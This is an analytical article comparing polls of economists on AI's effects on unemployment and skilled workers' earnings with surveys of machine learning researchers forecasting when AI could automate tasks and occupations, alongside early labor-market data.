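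Iván Werning of MIT thought unemployment was more likely where displacement coincides with generous unemployment benefits. Earlier automation had not led to high unemployment overall, Werning noted, but this technology might be different. Syverson expected AI to hurt certain occupations substantially, but slow adoption and offsetting forces to soften the total effect. Acemoglu said the answer depended on choices by AI companies and employers. A "pro-worker AI path" wouldn't cause such unemployment, Acemoglu wrote, but companies weren't pursuing it.

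The votes on skilled workers look gloomier, partly because the statement could more easily be true. "Substantial" describes the number of workers affected, not the size of their losses, so the statement would hold if AI slightly reduced the prospects of many lawyers and programmers. It could also hold if skilled workers did no worse on average. Robert Shimer agreed with it while expecting AI to hurt some high-skilled workers and help others, and Larry Samuelson made a similar comment. The votes therefore don't show that half the panel expects skilled workers as a group to earn less.

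On this statement, Werning reasoned that a machine that can do a lawyer's work affects the market much as a large number of new lawyers would, by adding supply and lowering the price. But Werning had low confidence in this because AI might also raise demand. If AI halves the hours needed to write a contract, lawyers' contract work falls by a quarter if clients order 50% more contracts, but rises by half if they order three times as many.

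Hurst expected some educated workers who lost their jobs to take worse ones. Acemoglu, who voted "uncertain," agreed that this might happen and wrote that high-skilled workers may adapt better to AI and "take jobs away from low-skill workers." Syverson said that AI could in theory reduce skilled workers' earnings, but that the early research showed no sign of it.

### What changed between 2017 and 2026

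In 2017, 43% of the US panel, by weight, agreed that robots and AI were likely to increase long-term unemployment substantially. In 2026, 9% agreed with a statement that has little in common with the 2017 one, so the lower figure doesn't show that concern collapsed.

| | September 2017 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Robots and AI | AI |
| Measure | Number of workers unemployed for long periods | Unemployment rates |
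| Horizon | None | Ten years |
| Institutions and job training | Held fixed | Not mentioned |
| Strength of the claim | "is likely to" | "will" |
| Agree | 43% | 9% |
| Uncertain | 31% | Almost two-thirds |
| Disagree | 26% | 25% |

The change of measure alone could reverse a vote. For example, a labor force of 100 million people might have 4 million unemployed, 1 million of them long-term. If AI adds 500,000 people to the long-term group and nothing else changes, long-term unemployment rises by half, while the unemployment rate rises from 4% to 4.5%. Almost anyone would call the first increase substantial, but many would not say the same of the second.

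Most of the other changes also made the 2026 statement harder to agree with. The 2017 statement had no deadline, so an economist who expected trouble in the 2040s could agree with it but not with the 2026 one. Economists who expected governments to retrain displaced workers had to ignore that in 2017 but could take it into account in 2026. An economist who put the chance of a large rise at 60% could accept "is likely to" in 2017 but might reject "will" in 2026. But AI had become vastly more capable in the meantime, which would tend to raise agreement, so the panel could have grown more worried and still produced these figures.

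The share who disagreed was almost the same in both years, and the fall in agreement was matched by a rise in "uncertain" votes, so even at face value the votes don't show economists becoming reassured. Some of the voters were also different. Nordhaus, who strongly disagreed in 2017, didn't answer in 2026, and Angus Deaton, who had expected long-term unemployment to rise, was no longer on the list.

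Two of the 2026 statements repeat earlier ones word for word, so they are a better guide to whether anyone changed their mind. These statements, on skilled workers' earnings and on education, come from *AI and the Labor Market*, an earlier Clark Center poll that listed the same 41 US economists as the 2023 growth poll. Commenting on the education statement in the earlier poll, Acemoglu thought that higher education would "most likely remain protected from AI." In 2026 Acemoglu wrote that AI was creating "huge uncertainty about the labor market and jobs" that would affect education. Samuelson had first written that AI might make education even more important, and in 2026 wrote mainly of uncertainty.

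Scheinkman's comments also changed, though not on the same statement. In the earlier poll, Scheinkman expected AI to take longer than the hype suggested to affect large numbers of skilled workers. In 2026, Scheinkman reported a drop in demand for new workers in many of the sectors affected by AI. Judith Chevalier of Yale took nearly the same view in both polls. According to Chicago Booth Review, Chevalier agreed in the earlier poll that the returns to education would become more uncertain, citing programs that train people for particular professions. Chevalier gave the same reason in 2026, with law school as the example.

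The earlier poll also included a statement that AI would measurably increase income inequality, and two MIT economists who study automation differed on it. Acemoglu agreed with it, expecting less educated workers to bear most of the displacement. David Autor thought AI "slightly more likely to do the opposite," and hoped that fewer well-paid jobs would require a four-year degree.

### Whether other economists agree

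Another panel answered a similar question in May 2023. The CfM-CEPR survey polls economists in Europe for two research networks, the Centre for Macroeconomics and the Centre for Economic Policy Research. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy* (Ilzetzki and Jain, 2023) reports the panel's predictions of how AI would affect global growth, and unemployment in high-income countries, over the following decade. Most members thought AI was unlikely to affect employment rates, and the rest were split between predicting higher and lower unemployment. Most also expected AI to raise global growth from an average of 4% a year to between 4 and 6%.

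The CfM-CEPR survey used a similar horizon and measure to the Clark Center's 2026 statement, and in both surveys only a minority predicted higher unemployment. The large difference between them, "no effect" in the CfM-CEPR survey and "uncertain" in the Clark Center's, may be smaller than it seems. CfM-CEPR panelists were predicting a direction, and most said they were very uncertain of their answers. An economist who expected no change, but wouldn't be shocked by a large one, could easily answer "no effect" to CfM-CEPR and "uncertain" to the Clark Center.

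Economists outside the Clark Center's panel are uncertain too. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see* reports on a joint statement by economists about how little they know about where AI is taking the economy. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, on leave at the AI company Anthropic, added that steam, electricity and computers had each given societies decades to adapt, while AI "may give us only a few years." If he is right, Reis's argument from history is weaker than it looks, because workers in the past had time to retire or retrain before machines took over most of their occupation.

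American workers are more alarmed than the economists. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. If workers were right on average, one in five would lose a job that way. This wouldn't strictly contradict the panel, because people who soon find another job add little to the unemployment rate, but few of the panelists' comments anticipate job losses on that scale.

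### The labor data so far

The clearest sign of damage is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, three Stanford researchers, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement. According to The Next Web, Brynjolfsson's dashboard, built with the payroll company ADP from records of 4.6 million workers, shows employment of this age group in these jobs shrinking by more than 4% a year.

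These figures are compatible with the panel's reluctance to predict higher unemployment. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people in the labor force are young workers in highly exposed jobs. If a fifth of those jobs disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. It would rise by less if some of them went back to university or stopped looking for work. The figures fit better with the view of the 69% who expected more uncertainty about the returns to education, since those returns begin with a graduate's first job.

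Studies of the whole workforce have found little effect on employment, but they conflict on pay. Apollo's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), a white paper from an asset manager, uses data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 to compare changes in those more exposed to AI with changes in the others. It found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. The International Center for Law and Economics (2026), a think tank, cites a January 2026 survey covering nearly 36% of the US workforce. That survey found slightly higher wages in exposed occupations and no detectable drop in job openings.

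Apollo's result would support Scheinkman's expectation that AI would hurt wages before it raised unemployment. But service workers and the lowest paid lost the most, and there was no significant effect on top earners. That pattern is closer to Acemoglu's forecast than to that of the 51% who expected harm to skilled workers. Apollo's comparison also assumes that pay in the two groups of occupations would have moved in parallel without AI. That is doubtful around 2023, because low-wage workers had just received unusually large raises during the post-pandemic labor shortage, and those raises would have shrunk even without AI.

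Part of the conflict may come from differences over which jobs count as exposed to AI. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, argues that researchers measure exposure in five different ways, which disagree most where the stakes are highest. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same wage records because they count different occupations as exposed.

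## How the economists compare with machine learning researchers

While the Clark Center polled economists about jobs and pay, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led surveys asking machine learning researchers when machines would be able to do people's work. The two groups were mostly forecasting different things, so the differences between their answers don't necessarily mean that the economists were complacent or the researchers excitable.

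### The surveys of 2016 and 2023

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which was sent to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey, which was sent to authors from six conferences and journals and received 2,778 replies.

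Each respondent gave three points on a timeline, for example the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of some event. Grace's team fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the average curve reached a 50% chance.

| | 2016 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 21% | 15% |
| High-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2047 |
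| Full automation of labor | 2138 | 2116 |
| Truck driver | 2027 | About 2035 |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Between 2031 and 2035 |
| Surgeon | 2053 | After 2053 |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on region | After surgeon, before 2116 |

The 2023 dates for the four occupations are approximate. Grace and colleagues plotted them on a chart, where truck driving falls between two tasks that researchers expected in about 2035. They noted that the dates for three of the occupations had moved later since 2016, while the date for "AI researcher" had moved earlier.

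The response rate was 15%, so the results could be skewed if people with strong views about AI were more likely to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace argues that this is unlikely to have mattered much, since the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner but were less likely to reply, a known bias that would make the survey's forecasts later. Grace also ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" when the *FAQ* was published.

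### Why occupations got later dates than tasks

Machine learning researchers' 2023 forecasts put high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor 69 years apart. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor means the same for every occupation. The two dates should nearly coincide, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation.

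Different respondents, chosen at random, answered the two questions, so few individuals contradicted themselves, but the gap between the answers is too large to be chance. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the raw answers from 2023. Among respondents who were asked for the chance of each event within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations. The researchers also expected machines to master the occupation of AI researcher decades after mastering every task, although those tasks include everything an AI researcher does.

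Grace and colleagues don't know why this happens. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents had to give dates for automating the four occupations in the table and name a job they expected to be among the last to go. When people think about a surgeon, they may think of obstacles they would miss when asked about "every task". Grace and colleagues suggest in the paper's 2024 preprint that some respondents may also have answered about adoption, despite an instruction to "Think feasibility, not adoption." If so, the 2116 date is partly a forecast about the economy, which is closer to what the Clark Center's panelists were judging.

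A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and estimated the years in which high-level machine intelligence would reach them, while the rest estimated its probability by fixed years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

Adamczewski recommends pooling the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The practical reason is that of seven academic articles that cited either original result, six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and none gave only the later one. A writer can make economists look complacent by quoting the survey's date for tasks, 2047, or prudent by quoting its date for occupations, 2116. But 2073 is a compromise between two sets of answers that differ widely, and it would be a mistake to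 treat it as a typical researcher's view.

Walsh (2017) came closer to the economists' subject in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. He asked experts in robotics and AI which occupations were at risk of automation over the next two decades. The experts thought a significant number were, but they were more cautious than people outside the field. They also expected human-level machines decades later than the public did. Their median dates, 2065 for the roboticists and 2061 for the AI experts, are close to those in Grace's 2016 survey. Walsh concluded that technical barriers might give society more time to prepare than the public feared. "At risk" describes what machines might be able to do, however, not whether unemployment would rise.

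### From a driverless truck to an unemployed driver

The researchers estimated when machines could do a job better and more cheaply than people. The economists judged whether unemployment or earnings would change substantially, usually within a set period. Several things have to happen before a machine's ability to do a job affects unemployment or earnings, and truck driving is an example.

Suppose a country has a labor force of 160 million, including 2 million truck drivers, and that in 2027 machines become able to drive any route better and more cheaply than a person. The researchers' 2016 forecast of machine capability would then be exactly right, but adoption would take longer. Haulage firms would need permits, insurance and new vehicles, and many would run their old trucks until they wore out. If half the trucks were driverless after ten years, a million driving jobs would have gone.

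Displacement would be smaller than that. If 400,000 of those drivers retired or quit and their employers didn't replace them, firms would have dismissed 600,000 people, or 60,000 a year. If each dismissed driver took a year to find other work, about 60,000 would be unemployed at any one time, or 0.04% of the labor force. Even if all 600,000 were still looking for work at the end of the decade, the unemployment rate would be only about 0.4 percentage points higher. An economist who had voted against a "substantial" rise in unemployment would also be right, even if most of the drivers ended up in much worse jobs.

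Jobs can also disappear before machines can do the whole occupation. If trucks could drive themselves only on highways, firms might need people just for the first and last miles. The number of drivers could then fall by half even though truck driving wouldn't count as automated under Grace's definition. Job losses could therefore begin before the researchers' dates.

The two groups' forecasts may also be compatible because they cover different periods. The Clark Center's May 2026 statement on unemployment covered the ten years to 2036, while the researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Someone who accepted the researchers' date could easily have voted "uncertain," as almost two-thirds of the panel did in the weighted results.

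In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern several worrying scenarios, including economic ones, deserved over the next thirty years. For near-full automation that "leaves most people economically powerless," 47% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and for AI worsening economic inequality, 71% did. These ratings suggest that many researchers saw more at stake than a few occupations, but they aren't forecasts, since a respondent might be very concerned about something unlikely but disastrous.

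### How the 2016 forecasts have held up

Several of the 2016 forecasts can now be checked, and those on mathematics were much too late. Grace and colleagues reported even odds of AI matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, by about 2050, and of routinely proving theorems fit for top journals by about 2059. By 2023 the date for proving such theorems had come down to 2045, and researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2050.

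In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, 24 years before the date forecast in 2023. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In October OpenAI released hundreds of other AI-generated results, according to Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff's *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). The Navier–Stokes solution doesn't fully meet the 2016 milestone on theorems, which also required machines to come up with the theorems themselves, because people had posed the problem. But 2059 now looks too late as the date by which machines have an even chance of reaching that milestone.

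The researchers were too optimistic about physical work. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that a robot would be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee by about 2022. In 2023 they still thought this was some years away. They also moved their forecast for truck driving about eight years later. The date they gave for truck driving in 2016 is still a year away, but a survey that ended in February 2026 still included robotaxis that can drive anywhere a person can in a scenario for 2030.

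The forecast for AI researchers, 2096 at the earliest, is harder to check because machines have taken over much of the work without replacing the occupation. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

A forecast that gives an event even odds of happening by a certain date should miss half the time, so it would prove little if self-driving trucks arrived later than the researchers forecast. The order of the forecasts is more informative. In 2016 the researchers expected machines to replace drivers and shop assistants decades before they could do original mathematics. A government that had relied on this order would have prepared to retrain truck drivers, and might have given little thought to highly educated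 workers, whose earnings are now a concern for about half of the Clark Center's US panel.

### One survey of both groups

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to a direct comparison in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for which they put the same questions to economists and AI specialists. According to a summary of the study from the Forecasting Research Institute, the respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with records of exceptional accuracy and 401 members of the public. The economists came partly from the Clark Center's US panel. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

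Respondents first gave the odds that AI's capabilities in 2030 would best match each of three scenarios:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review like a good doctoral student and do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robots can do the dishes as quickly as people.
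- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers and paralegals, and robots can help in any home or factory.

Karger and colleagues told respondents to count an ability only if AI could match people on both cost and reliability, whether or not anyone was using it. On average, the economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%, or 61% combined. The AI experts' total was 62%, so these economists, at least, were no more doubtful about the technology than the AI experts were. The public's total was 59% and the forecasters' was 55%.

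The groups' economic forecasts were also similar. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5%, compared with typical baseline forecasts of 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. They also expected a small decline in labor force participation, which Karger and colleagues describe as consistent with demographic change. The decline may be larger than demographic change alone would explain. The Forecasting Research Institute mentions a forecast of 58% for participation in 2050, well below the Congressional Budget Office's projection of 62.2%, which also allows for an aging population.

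Respondents then forecast the economy in each scenario. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected economic growth of 3.5% a year and a fall in labor force participation from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed roughly half of the decline by 2050 to AI, or about 10 million jobs. Yet they forecast unemployment of only 6%, lower than in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. Several Clark Center panelists also expected participation to fall without high unemployment. The economists in this study were not very sure of this pattern, and their 80% range for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%.

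Because respondents gave both odds and conditional forecasts, Karger and colleagues could work out where the disagreement came from. For example, suppose two experts both expect 2% growth if AI progress is slow and 4% if it is rapid. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%, their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3%, and the difference comes entirely from their views on AI capabilities. If they agree on the odds but one expects rapid progress to bring 3% growth and the other 8%, the difference is about economics. Among the study's experts, much more of the disagreement was about economics. Forecasts also varied more within each group than between the groups.

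The survey ended months before the mathematical results of September and October 2026, and the economists might now consider the rapid scenario more likely. But by their conditional forecasts, even an economist who became certain of rapid progress would move only from the median forecast of 2.5% growth to 3.5%.

The study's AI experts were a different group from the researchers in Grace's surveys, so it doesn't show that economists agree with those researchers. The experts worked at leading AI companies, research institutions and American think tanks, while Grace's respondents had published technical papers, and 82% of those in the 2016 survey were academics. People who study AI policy have probably thought more about slow regulators and cautious employers than people who design learning algorithms have.

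### Whether machines could do the new jobs too

The economists' strongest argument is that the work machines can't yet do limits how much AI can speed things up. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test on patients. An AI that designs it in an afternoon shortens the whole process by only a fifth. It may also create work, because hospitals would need more people to run trials if there were many more drugs to test. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute study added that power plants and data centers take years to build, and that electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Daron Acemoglu's estimate, the most skeptical that Karger and colleagues cite, is that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the near term.

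People who expect much more capable AI reply that this holds only while machines can do some tasks and not others. High-level machine intelligence covers every task, including those that don't exist yet. If AI can both design the drugs and run the trials, the new jobs go to machines too. Past experience is then a poor guide, because no earlier machine could do the work it created. *More than programming?* (2023) recounts that the economist Wassily Leontief made a similar point in 1952 using the example of horses. Horses still had plenty of work in 1900, after more than a century of industrial machinery, but it would have been wrong to conclude that they always would.

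Some economists also take this possibility seriously. Karger and colleagues describe a model by Anton Korinek in which growth could exceed 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute the gains. They also cite a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

People can do some things that horses can't, such as retrain, own shares in the machines and vote. Even if machines were better than people at everything, people could still have work as long as there weren't enough machines to do it all, but the pay could be terrible. If a machine that costs $2 an hour writes four reports an hour and a person writes one, nobody will pay the person more than 50 cents an hour. Most people would stop looking for work at that wage, so the unemployment rate might hardly move.

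The economists can also answer that the definition in Grace's surveys excludes work for which being human is an advantage in its own right, such as serving on a jury. Even after machines could do everything else, there could still be paid work for nurses, performers or priests whose patients, audiences and congregations want a person. How many people could live on such work would depend on how much of their new wealth the machines' owners chose to spend on it.
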